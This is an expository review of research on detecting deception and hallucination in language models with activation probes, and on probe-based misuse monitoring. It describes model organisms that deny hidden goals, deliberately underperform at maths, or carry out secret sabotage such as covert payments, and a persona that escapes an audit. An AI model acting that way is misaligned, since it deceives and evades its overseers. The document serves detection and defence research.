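Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, tried this at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. They define their target as a knowing falsehood, a statement that the model believes to be false. (By this definition, a mistaken model can tell a knowing falsehood that happens to be true.)

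Hollinsworth and colleagues distinguish contextual from introspective falsehoods, both of which the model tells knowingly. Contextual falsehoods contradict the conversation itself, for example when an assistant misreports the output of a tool. With introspective falsehoods, such as the denial of a hidden goal, nobody can tell from the transcript whether the model is lying. Contextual falsehoods are much easier to collect because the same labelled transcript can be run through any competent model. The researchers trained their probes almost entirely on contextual falsehoods and tested whether the probes would also detect introspective ones.

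Their dataset, FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, which they call families. About three quarters come from existing datasets, to which the researchers added a follow-up question:

| First reply | Answer to "Did you answer accurately?" | Label of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| True | Yes | Honest |
| True | No | Falsehood |
| False | Yes | Falsehood |
| False | No | Honest |

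This design rules out some simple shortcuts. Suppose a linear probe could use only two facts, adding a points if the first reply was false and b points if the answer is "Yes". The two falsehoods would score 0 and a + b, and the two honest answers would score a and b. Both pairs add up to a + b, so the falsehoods cannot both score higher than both honest answers. A linear probe can therefore succeed on all four cases only if the model has already computed whether the answer fits the facts.

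The dataset has weaknesses. Other models wrote nearly all the transcripts, few include reasoning, and most of the situations are artificial. The researchers estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong, based on a check by Claude Fable 5.

The four kinds of probe all use six layers spread over the model. The simplest fits a logistic regression to the last token at each layer and averages the six results. The most complex, the axial probe, is a small transformer that combines information across the tokens of the final question and answer, and then across layers. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the simple probe has 30,726 parameters and the axial probe has 7.6 million. A researcher can inspect the simple probe's six directions, but would need to do separate interpretability work to understand an axial probe.

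To score a reply, the researchers usually add a follow-up question and fill in two answers in turn, one that would be a lie and one that would be truthful. They then subtract the truthful answer's score from the lie's score. A conversation about fraud might raise both scores, but this doesn't affect the difference.

### Sabotage by agents

The main test of detection in long tasks was SHADE-Arena, where a system prompt tells an agent to carry out a hidden side task while doing an ordinary job. In one scenario, the user wants to repay about ten friends after a holiday, and the agent must also secretly send $5,000 to another account. After each step, the researchers appended the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and scored the possible answers. The best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the strongest monitor that read only the text of the agent's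 actions. On a second benchmark, BashArena, the figures were 98.0% and 97.6%.

The difference was larger at a strict threshold. At a 1% false positive rate, one of Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes on Qwen3.5-397B caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the sabotage began than a text monitor running on Kimi K3. But the researchers set these thresholds on the test data, whereas an operator would have to choose one in advance. They also chose a more specific follow-up question for BashArena, about "a hidden side task", because more general questions caused false positives in its long runs.

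The text monitors never saw the order to sabotage, while the probes used activations computed after the agent had read it. A probe that detected only the order would not have scored perfectly, because innocent steps before the sabotage counted as negatives. Even so, the results show only that probes can detect sabotage requested by a prompt, not how well they would detect sabotage that an agent chose by itself.

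More training data improved the probes throughout the range tested, from about 3,000 to 153,000 transcripts, with no sign of levelling off. Variety mattered less than expected, as using more families changed the average AUROC by at most 0.005 with 39,000 transcripts. Probes did far worse on the smallest model in each series than on the larger ones. The four probe designs scored within 0.05 AUROC of one another on most of the larger models, but on Kimi K3 the axial probe reached 0.98 and the simple one 0.89.

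### Falsehoods that the text does not reveal

In one test of introspective falsehoods, Hollinsworth and colleagues took exam questions that a model had answered identically ten times out of ten and added a note that the answer key gives a certain letter. If the model switches its answer because of the note and later says it would have given the new answer without it, it is knowingly stating a falsehood. On Qwen3.5-9B and larger models, the axial probe separated these statements from honest ones with near-perfect AUROC.

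A simpler method, called self-report, did almost as well on this test. The model is asked whether it was honest, and the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" are compared. Even when the model answers "Yes", the probability of "No" may be higher after a lie than after a true statement. Self-report needs access to these probabilities but not to activations.

Probes had a clearer advantage on political censorship. The researchers reused the 90 questions of Casademunt and colleagues, who had found strong evidence that censored models know the suppressed facts. When Casademunt's group fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking to be honest about unrelated subjects, the share of these facts that it revealed over ten answers rose from 26% to 73%. In the newer study, every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model, while self-report ranged from 0.70 to 0.96 on the Qwen3.5 models. The test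 was easier than real use because it excluded the 81% to 92% of answers that were neither clearly truthful nor clearly deceptive. For some models, the honest answers also came from very few questions, so the probes could have partly detected the subject of the question instead of deception.

The closest comparison with Cooney's results comes from hidden goals. Hollinsworth and colleagues took seven of the organisms built on Qwen 3.6 27B and added one of their own, which promotes a fictional cloud provider called Bird Labs. They asked each organism about its own goal, so that a denial was a lie, and about the goals of the others, so that a denial was honest. They removed the model's reasoning and added the question "Did you respond truthfully?":

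| Hidden goal or belief | AUROC, axial probe | AUROC, self-report | Lies the probe caught at 2% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote Bird Labs | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% |
| Protect animal welfare | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% |
| Flatter Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% |
| Invent citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% |
| Promote itself | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% |
| The user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% |
| The user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% |
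| Underperform in maths | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% |

The probe's AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% on five of the eight organisms. The transcripts alone could not have produced these results, since an honest denial and a false one look alike. But self-report had a median AUROC of 91.3%, slightly above the probe's 90.8%, and did much better on the two gender organisms. The probe does detect something about the model's hidden goals, but on these organisms the model's own answer probabilities reveal about as much.

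Within each organism, lies and honest denials concern different goals, so a probe could separate them by the subject of the question alone. Another comparison partly addresses this by using two organisms that deny the same goal when only one of them has it, and the AUROC was 99.5%. The two organisms may also differ in ways unrelated to lying, but a probe that relied only on those differences would not be expected to do well within a single organism.

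The probe's one clear failure is on the maths organism. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that this organism may not believe it has the hidden goal when it denies having it. It tends to reason that it is "trained to" underperform, whereas other organisms state what they do or know. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, also performed worst on this organism. The probe's AUROC rose to 93% when the conversation already contained an example of the organism doing badly at maths.

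This explanation is possible but hard to test. The maths organism's reasoning includes explicit statements that it underperforms, and the researchers accepted the same kind of statement as evidence of belief for the other organisms. If a failure to detect a lie counts as evidence that the model didn't believe it was lying, no missed lie can count against the detector. The higher score with an example doesn't settle the question either, because the example adds evidence against the denial to the conversation, which makes the denial more like the contextual falsehoods in the training data.

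### Why the two studies differ

Cooney concluded that current detectors lose most of their power on trained lies, while Hollinsworth and colleagues found that theirs work on most of the same model organisms. Part of the difference comes from the choice of metric. Cooney highlights balanced accuracy at a threshold set on ordinary replies, and Hollinsworth and colleagues highlight AUROC, which needs no threshold.

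The results are much closer at a strict threshold. On the seven shared organisms, the axial probe caught a median of 37% of the lies at a 2% false positive rate, or a balanced accuracy of about 0.68. Cooney's "did you lie" probe scored 0.65 with a threshold set on unrelated text, which is a harder test than using one set on the organism's own honest answers.

There is also a real improvement. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared their axial probe with the "did you lie" probe by AUROC on these seven kinds of organism:

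| Probe | Four AuditBench-style organisms | Two gender organisms | Maths organism | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Did you lie" | about 0.74 | about 0.83 | about 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Axial | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Linear on one layer, trained on FIBS | 0.72 to 0.80 | 0.81 to 0.92 | 0.60 to 0.79 | 0.74 to 0.86 |

Cooney adapted four secrets, such as inventing citations, from AuditBench, an earlier collection of organisms. The ranges in the last row cover the four deeper layers the researchers tried. At the worst of these layers, a linear probe trained on FIBS was no better than Cooney's, so the larger dataset alone does not explain the gain. At the best layer, about 0.09 of the 0.19 difference comes from the design of the axial probe, and the rest comes from other differences that the researchers did not separate.

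Several differences between the studies could matter. Cooney trained the probe only on answers about which country a city is in. Cooney's honest examples were answers to control questions, such as whether the model knows the user's age, while Hollinsworth and colleagues used denials of other goals. Cooney also averaged over organisms built on both Qwen models, while the newer study used only Qwen 3.6, where the gender belief had carried over better to new tasks.

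In this comparison, the axial probe also had the model's reasoning in its context, which contains the secret. Without the reasoning and with a follow-up question, its median on the same seven organisms was still 0.90. Over all eight organisms in that set-up, the median was 0.91 for the axial probe and 0.90 for the simple probe that averages six layers. The more complex design therefore helps little once there is a follow-up question, perhaps because the question makes the model gather the relevant information at the last token, where a linear probe can read it.

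### One model, two personas

One line in the Bird Labs organism's system prompt marks the user as an enterprise or a free customer. The model steers enterprise customers' questions about computer chips towards Bird Labs and denies doing so, but behaves like the original model with free customers. In validation tests, it recommended Bird Labs to enterprise customers in 158 of 159 cases and never to free customers, and it told both groups that it had no such goal.

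Hollinsworth and colleagues' axial probe separated denials to enterprise customers from honest answers almost perfectly (AUROC 0.997). It did worse on denials to free customers (AUROC 0.745), flagging only 2% of them at the threshold where it caught 94% of the enterprise denials. The researchers suggest that the model adopts a different persona for each kind of customer, and that the free-tier persona "believes" it has no hidden goal. Its denials would then be sincere, though an AUROC well above 0.5 suggests that the activations still differ somewhat from those of ordinary honest answers.

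The information is still in the model's weights. The researchers had also trained the model to reveal its goal to enterprise customers who give a password. In one of 100 tests with the free tier, the password made the model recite the Bird Labs instructions. But Cooney's definition requires a belief to be present in the conversation where the model speaks, so by that definition stored information is not enough to make a denial a lie.

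An auditor who questioned the model only as a free customer would get denials that looked truthful in both the text and the probe's output, and could wrongly conclude that the model had no hidden goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore think that ambitious audits before release will need a better understanding of personas.

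## Hallucination: detecting it and tracing its cause

A hallucination is false content that a language model presents as confidently as a fact, such as an invented citation or a wrong birthplace. The false denials in the previous section counted as lies only if the model believed the opposite. A model that makes up a birthplace for an athlete it knows nothing about may have no belief about it, so there may be no conflict between belief and statement for a lie detector to find. The activations may still show that the model is guessing, and many hallucination detectors rely on this.

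Researchers define hallucination differently. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker et al., 2024) counts every error as a hallucination, and cites a review that found 31 frameworks for the term. Other studies count only claims that a supplied document does not support. This makes scores from different papers hard to compare.

### Sampling ten answers

One way to catch a guess is to ask the same question several times. A model that has learned the answer should keep giving it, while a model that is guessing will often change its answer. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar turned this into a measure called semantic entropy in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023). They sample several answers, group the ones that mean the same, and measure how widely the answers spread over the groups. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other, which a second language model judges. In the simplest version,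 the measure is

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of the samples in group k.

Suppose that a model answers a question about a footballer's birthplace ten times. Six answers mean Leeds, three mean York and one means Hull. The semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90. Two other outcomes mark the ends of the scale:

| Ten sampled answers | Sizes of the groups | Semantic entropy |
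|---|---|---|
| All mean Leeds, in four different wordings | 10 | 0 |
| Six Leeds, three York, one Hull | 6, 3, 1 | 0.90 |
| Ten different cities | 1 each | 2.30 |

The grouping matters because a model can phrase one answer in many ways. If the four wordings in the first row occurred four, three, two and one times, and each counted as a separate answer, the entropy would be 1.28, even though all ten responses name the same city.

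Semantic entropy detects inconsistency, which often but not always accompanies an error. If the footballer in the first row was born in Hull, all ten answers are wrong, but the semantic entropy is still zero, so the method misses the error.

### Predicting the spread from one pass

Measuring semantic entropy by sampling takes five to ten times as much compute as generating a single answer. To avoid this, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained a linear probe to predict semantic entropy from a single pass through the model. For each training question, they stored the activation from one answer, then sampled ten more answers and labelled the question as high or low in semantic entropy. The probe, a logistic regression, learned to predict this label from the activation. Training the probe doesn't require knowing the correct answers, because the labels come from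 the model's own behaviour.

Across several models and question sets, the probes predicted high or low semantic entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95. They did only slightly worse when applied to the last token of the question, so an operator could stop a doubtful answer before the model starts generating it.

Some of the highest scores come from BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, where a probe can do well just by recognising the type of question. Many of the questions ask for a yes or a no, so they allow few different meanings and tend to have low semantic entropy. Kossen and colleagues point this out and also ran a better test, in which they added to trivia questions a passage from which Llama-2-7B could work out the answer. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimated probability of high entropy, which had clustered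 around 0.9, also fell, although the probe's training data included no questions with passages.

Kossen and colleagues then used the semantic entropy probes to detect wrong answers, and compared them with accuracy probes, which learn directly from labels of right and wrong. Both did about equally well on familiar tasks, but on new tasks the semantic entropy probes' AUROC was 0.02 to 0.11 higher, depending on the model. They suggest that an accuracy probe may learn which subjects in the training data the model is bad at, which doesn't help elsewhere. Uncertainty is a property of the model itself and may look more similar across tasks. Sampling ten answers still detected errors more accurately than the probes, but it takes more computation.

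In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026), the probes added only 1.3 to 6.7 milliseconds to the roughly 4.3 seconds the model took to generate a response.

### Errors at the answer token

Most earlier probes read the last token of the question or of the reply. Orgad and colleagues found a better place. In the sentence "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", everything that makes the answer right or wrong is in "Hartford". They used a language model to find these exact answer tokens and trained linear probes on the activations there. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the AUROC for detecting errors rose as follows:

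| Where the probe reads | Trivia questions | Pronoun resolution | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Last token of the reply | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Best method without activations | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The last row covers methods that use the model's output probabilities or prompt it to judge whether its answer is true. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the advantage over the last token of the reply was much smaller for trivia (0.83 against 0.81).

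The probes transferred poorly between tasks. Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each of ten datasets and tested it on the others. Most AUROCs were above 0.5, but this is weak evidence for a general signal of truth, because a simple baseline usually did as well or better. The baseline was the lowest output score among the answer tokens, which needs no training. The test also favoured the probes by counting a reversed signal as a success, so an AUROC of 0.3 became 0.7. Probes did transfer between tasks that need similar skills, such as different sets of factual questions.

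Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several skill-specific ways of encoding truth, which they present as a challenge to Marks and Tegmark's more universal truth direction. Their experiment shows that the best direction differs between tasks. But a probe can fail on a new task even when a shared signal is present, as Yoo and Skapars found for deception, so the result doesn't show that the model uses different mechanisms.

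*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) supports the finding about directions. It reports that the signal is almost entirely a difference between the average activations for true and false content, which explains why simple linear probes can outperform more elaborate ones. But this difference points in unrelated directions in different domains, so a probe has to be adapted to each domain. The study used prepared pairs of examples, and its description of the activations didn't carry over directly to text the model wrote freely.

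Orgad and colleagues also asked which errors a probe can recognise. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and sorted the questions by the pattern of answers. Probes that read a single answer could identify questions on which the model gave more than ten different answers, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90 across four models. For questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time, the AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.67. This suggests that activations reveal uncertainty much more clearly than falsehood. Semantic entropy also misses consistent errors.

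A probe can sometimes pick out the right answer from a model's activations even when the model usually gives the same wrong one. When a probe chose among the 30 answers, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points for some groups of questions, including questions that the model usually got wrong in the same way and only occasionally got right. The probe had been trained on labelled answers to the same kind of question, so this doesn't show that the model itself could have made the better choice.

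### Invented names in long answers

A chat model's reply may contain dozens of claims, most of them true, so a single score for the whole reply is of little use. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built a detector that scores every token as the model writes, to find invented entities such as people, places, dates and citations.

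To get labels, the researchers had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each entity in thousands of long answers and mark the entities it could not support. A person who repeated the work on 50 entities agreed with 84% of the labels. The researchers also planted 904 errors in passages from Wikipedia. Claude found 80.6% of them, but also marked 15.8% of the unchanged entities as false. The labels used for testing contain the same kind of noise, so the scores below are approximate.

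The detector is a linear probe on a late layer. Often only part of an entity is wrong. In "born in 2002", for example, the error may be only in the final "02". The training loss therefore starts by counting every token equally and gradually shifts to the highest-scoring token in each entity. After that shift, the probe has to give a high score to at least one token of an invented entity and low scores to all the tokens of a real one.

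A second version adds LoRA adapters, which are small trainable changes to the model's weights. This detector no longer just reads the model, because the changes can also affect what the model writes. The researchers reduced this side effect by penalising differences from the original model's predictions, with only a slight loss in detection. AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B was:

| Test set | Perplexity | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
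|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Maths solutions | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Perplexity measures how unlikely a model's output is under its own probabilities, and token entropy measures how spread out those probabilities are for the next token. The probes' training data contained no medical questions or maths. Their success on maths is surprising, since a calculation can be wrong without containing an invented entity.

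On the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, token entropy beat the linear probe on trivia (0.94 against 0.92), and semantic entropy was slightly ahead on maths (0.852 against 0.845). Uncertainty measures are strong alternatives to the probe for short answers. The probe has a clear advantage on long answers, but it needs long answers in its training data. Probes trained only on trivia stayed about 0.10 AUROC behind on long text, however many trivia questions they were trained on.

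At a false-positive rate of 10%, the LoRA probe caught 72% of the invented entities in the long factual answers. In an answer with 50 entities, ten of them invented, it would flag about seven of the ten and four of the 40 real ones. This might help a reader decide what to double-check, but a second experiment showed that it is not good enough to block answers automatically. The researchers stopped Llama-3.3-70B and made it decline whenever any token scored above a threshold. Without the monitor, the model attempted about 80% of a set of hard factual questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. A strict threshold made its remaining answers more reliable, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully meant losing about half of the correct answers.

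Obeso and colleagues also ran text written by one model through a second model and applied the second model's detector. AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the score on the second model's own text. A model's activations can therefore distinguish invented names from real ones even when the model only processes the text, so the detector does not depend on a signal of guessing found only in the model that wrote it. Detectors on larger models did better, and all detectors did worse on text from larger models, possibly because the model processing the text has not learned some of the true but obscure facts in it.

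*Grounding Probes* (2026) takes this further and detects hallucinations using only an observer model's activations, much as Zhang and colleagues did for misleading agents. Its probe scored 0.894 over all the data but 0.859 when averaged over the types of task, because hallucinations are more common in some tasks than in others and a detector can raise its overall score by recognising the task. For two models that hallucinated in only about 10% of cases, a measure that combines precision and recall fell from 0.76 to about 0.40. The study doesn't test a probe on the writing model's own activations, so we don't know how much performance is lost by using the observer's instead.

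Any of these detectors that target entities can also miss errors that involve no invented entity, such as crediting one real scientist with another's discovery. Obeso and colleagues' labels sometimes cover the whole phrase in such cases, but their method isn't designed for these errors.

### Questions that have no answer

Models hallucinate when they lack the information for an answer, so a detector could look for that lack directly. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes and autoencoder features can distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions. They trained on 2,000 questions about short passages, which contained the answers to only half of them, and read the activations of the chat version of Gemma 2 at the last token.

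On new questions of the same kind, linear probes reached an accuracy of about 0.9 and the best single features about 0.8. The researchers then tried four other datasets:

- similar questions about shorter passages
- yes-or-no questions about passages
- equations in which a variable sometimes had no value
- questions about the age of a real celebrity or an invented one

The linear probe and several features did well on the equations at one layer and much worse at another. A few features matched the probe on the short passages. Most features did badly on the yes-or-no questions, and the probe did badly on the celebrities.

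Unlike the training questions, the celebrity questions can't be answered from a passage, so the answer depends on what the model remembers about a name. Training on passages does not reward a probe for detecting this, and the same may be true of single features. Heindrich and colleagues found features in the earlier layer that worked for celebrities, equations and yes-or-no questions, but these were not the ones they had picked by searching on passages. Combining several of the chosen features improved accuracy on familiar questions but not on new ones. They conclude that the usual search for features can fail even when good features exist.

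### Features for known and unknown names

A different way of searching had already produced features for exactly this case. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got everything wrong. They dropped the cases in between. Then they measured how often each autoencoder feature was active on the last token of a name:

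separation = share of unknown names with the feature active − share of known names with it active

To find features for known names, they reversed the subtraction.

The ranking used each feature's worst result across the four types of entity, so a feature with separations of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 would rank below one with 0.6 on all four. This was important because it rules out features that recognise only obscure films, for example, which a search on a single dataset would not do. The best features came from the middle layers. One was active on "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine", while its counterpart was active on Michael Jordan, "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine".

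These features affect whether the model answers. The researchers put 100 questions about unknown entities to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. When they added the unknown-name direction to the activations, the model declined to answer almost every time. When they edited the weights so that no part of the model could write along this direction, it declined much less often than the unedited model. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it led the model to make up an answer to a question it had previously declined, about an invented player called Wilson Brown.

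Random features added at the same strength served as a control. That strength was about twice the length of the whole activation, so these are drastic changes. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The edited weights are better evidence that the model relies on the direction, because they remove the direction instead of adding a large amount of it.

Ferrando and colleagues also traced part of what happens after the model recognises a name. In Gemma, early attention heads gather the name into its last token. Later heads fetch facts from that token and carry them to the end of the prompt, where the model writes its answer. These later heads attend much more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-name direction made them attend less even to a famous name, and adding the known-name direction had the opposite effect. Recognition therefore seems to control whether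 the model's fact-recall process runs at all.

The autoencoders had learned their features from the base model, but the features also controlled refusals in the chat model. Chat training therefore appears to have connected an existing representation of unknown entities to the words "I don't know", rather than creating a new one. The model's answers can still fail to match that representation. When the researchers asked the 2B model whether it was sure that it knew an entity, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones. The forum post *Abstention geometry* likewise reports that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct represents whether a question has an answer separately from its tendency to decline.

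### The circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced a related mechanism in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers first build a replacement model, which uses about 30 million features in place of the MLPs' neurons. These features reproduce what the MLPs compute, unlike those of an ordinary autoencoder. For a given prompt, the researchers draw a graph of which features strengthened or weakened which others on the way to the output. They then keep only the most important connections and group features with similar meanings.

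The graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, so researchers test it on that model. For "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph leads from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in Claude and switched on the California features, Claude answered "Sacramento".

The circuit for hallucination has declining as its default, as Anthropic's summary of the work, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, explains. It works in four steps:

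1. Features that stand for being unable to answer are active unless something suppresses them.
2. A familiar name in the question activates features for known entities.
3. The known-entity features inhibit the "cannot answer" features.
4. The refusal disappears and the model answers.

Nothing in these steps checks whether the model has the particular fact that the user wants. The circuit works as long as recognition and knowledge go together, and it goes wrong when they come apart:

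| The name is familiar | The model has the fact | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Correct answer |
| No | No | The model declines |
| Yes | No | Hallucination |
| No | Yes | Needless refusal |

The third row is the misfire that Lindsey and colleagues describe. VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* notes that models state falsehoods about well-known people and decline to answer questions about obscure ones, a pattern this misfire would explain. The fourth row follows from the same logic, but a model may seldom have stored any facts about a name so obscure.

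To test the circuit, the researchers asked Claude about a made-up person called Michael Batkin, and it declined to answer. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, Claude began to hallucinate once they injected activity that suggested familiarity. Ferrando and colleagues had got the same result with the name Wilson Brown, in another company's model and with a different kind of feature. Two independent demonstrations make it much more likely that the mechanism is real, and they show that false recognition can cause a hallucination. A few traced prompts can't show how many everyday hallucinations have this cause.

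Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the published cases are the successes. Even in these cases, the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model computes, and part of each activation is left in error terms that nobody can interpret. Some of the tests are also weaker than they look, because in the early layers the experimental set-up guarantees that the features respond as the graph predicts. The researchers therefore rely mostly on changes in the model's output.

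Two other gaps matter especially for hallucination. First, the method copies attention patterns from the original model without explaining them. In Gemma, the recognition features act partly by changing attention, so a graph made this way would miss that part of their effect. Second, the method traces active features and has trouble showing why a feature was inactive. In a study of a jailbreak, the graph showed how Claude came to write the start of some bomb-making instructions, but not why the refusal features did not activate.

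Some hallucinations don't involve names, and entity recognition doesn't explain them. When asked for the cosine of 23,423, Claude claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, so the number was probably a guess. When a user suggested an answer to the same problem, the model worked backwards from it and invented an intermediate step to reach it. In both cases the output looks like honest working.

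### From the circuit back to the detector

A probe alerts an operator when a token resembles those in known hallucinations. It covers whatever kinds of error its training labels cover, whether or not anyone understands their cause. The circuit explains one kind of error, which should occur when a name is familiar to the model but the fact is missing, and suggests an intervention that should prevent it. But tracing a prompt takes expert work, so it is suited to investigating the probe's alerts rather than replacing the probe.

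The circuit has so far contributed little to the detectors. Ferrando, Obeso and Nanda worked on both the study of entity features and the later detector of invented entities, so they knew the mechanism well, but the detector paper mentions it only as related work. The detector was trained on labels from web searches, and it reads a layer at about 95% of the model's depth, far from the middle layers where the recognition features were clearest.

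Ferrando and colleagues did test a feature as a detector. In the chat version of an earlier model, Gemma 2B, they looked for features that were more active before wrong answers than before right ones. The best one responds to text about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a fire whose cause is under investigation, and it predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73. The trained probes scored much higher, though the tests differ too much for a fair comparison. This feature tracks uncertainty and is separate from the recognition circuit.

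Influence in the other direction is also hard to find. Kossen and colleagues guessed that their probes might work by detecting a model's failure to gather facts about the subject of a question, and they recommended connecting this to mechanistic interpretability. Five months later, Ferrando and colleagues described such a failure, but they found it using sparse autoencoders and earlier studies of how models recall facts, and cited the probes only as related work.

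The mechanism may still explain why a detector on one model works on names that another model invented, as Obeso and colleagues found. The model being monitored may compute whether it recognises a name whenever it reads one, whichever model wrote it. To test this, someone could remove the recognition directions from the activations and measure how much worse the detector becomes.

The circuit also suggests a detector that doesn't depend on uncertainty. It would flag answers in which the model strongly recognises a name but shows little sign of having retrieved a fact about it. This might catch some of the consistent errors that semantic entropy misses and Orgad and colleagues' probes detected poorly. The detector would need a signal for successful retrieval as general as the existing features for names, and the failures on the answerability datasets suggest that finding one won't be easy.

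## Misuse monitoring: probes in deployed systems

Google has put activation probes into user-facing versions of Gemini to detect misuse, and Anthropic has run one on live traffic to Claude. A probe adds almost no computation, because it uses activations the model has already computed to write its reply. Checking every conversation with a second language model would take much more.

### The cost of a two-stage system

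In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) estimate how many arithmetic operations each model or probe needs per token. Llama-3.3-70B needs about 140 billion. A probe on one of its layers needs about 16,000, since each activation has only 8,192 entries. A small monitor such as Llama-3.1-8B needs 16 billion, about a million times as many as the probe, which gives the paper's reduction of six orders of magnitude.

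In a cascade, the probe scores everything and an expensive classifier reads only the share f that the probe passes on. The average cost per token is

cost = probe cost + f × classifier cost

If the probe passes on 2% of traffic to a classifier the size of Llama-3.3-70B, this comes to 16,000 + 0.02 × 140 billion, or about 2.8 billion operations. The last column compares each monitor with the cost of running Llama-3.3-70B itself:

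| Monitor | Operations per token | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on everything | 16,000 | 0.00001% |
| Probe, then 70B classifier on 2% | 2.8 billion | 2% |
| 8B classifier on everything | 16 billion | 11% |
| 70B classifier on everything | 140 billion | 100% |

The cascade uses a fiftieth of the compute needed to run the large classifier on everything, and about a sixth of that needed to run the small one. Almost all of the cascade's compute goes to the classifier, so doubling f roughly doubles the total, while making the probe a hundred times larger would not noticeably change it.

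The classifier receives only the conversations the probe flags, so it can correct the probe's false alarms but not its misses. A false alarm at this stage wastes only computation. Operators therefore want a first stage that flags nearly all misuse, even if most of the conversations it flags are harmless, as they will be when misuse is rare.

### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues built a probe for this first stage. It is meant to detect high-stakes conversations, a broader category than misuse that covers any conversation where what the model says or does could have serious real-world consequences, such as medical or investment advice. They chose probes over autoencoder features partly because of negative results like those described earlier for harmful requests.

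GPT-4o wrote the roughly 8,000 training examples. It first invented pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, with the same topic and kinds of people. It then wrote a message for each, varying the language, length and tone. In early attempts, telltale words too often gave away the label, so the researchers used a word-counting classifier to find and remove the worst examples.

They tested the probe on six other datasets, including medical records, mental-health posts and chats with an assistant. Five contain natural text, and the sixth contains synthetic conversations about using software tools. GPT-4o labelled the test data as well, so the probe may have learned GPT-4o's idea of high stakes, although human annotators largely agreed with the labels.

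A probe also needs a rule for pooling, meaning how it combines the scores of many tokens into one. McKenzie and colleagues compared six rules. Four of them appeared in earlier sections: the last token, the mean, the maximum and attention. The other two were, to their knowledge, new to probing. The softmax rule gives more weight to tokens with higher scores:

aₜ = exp(sₜ/φ) / Σᵤ exp(sᵤ/φ)

score = Σₜ aₜ sₜ

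Here sₜ is the probe's score for token t, and φ (set to 5) controls how strongly high scores dominate. The rolling-mean rule averages the scores over every run of 40 consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average.

The attention, softmax and mean rules worked best, and the last-token rule did consistently badly. The researchers suggest this is because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation, which only the three best rules take fully into account.

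The attention probe on Llama-3.3-70B had an average AUROC of 0.916, similar to monitors built from language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters but below larger ones. At a 1% false-positive rate, the probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language-model monitor 55%. McKenzie and colleagues argue that false-positive rates of 20% to 40%, at which the probe catches far more, could be acceptable in a first stage. But the second stage would then have to process at least a fifth of the harmless traffic, which by the formula above cuts the saving from fiftyfold to about fivefold at best.

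They also tested cascades, in which a language model read the conversations with probe scores closest to the median and the system averaged the two scores. A cascade that sent 40% of the conversations to a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B performed as well as that model alone reading all of them. The median was a sensible place to look for uncertain cases because half of each test set was high-stakes. In ordinary traffic, the median would probably fall among clearly harmless conversations, and the researchers don't recommend this rule for deployment.

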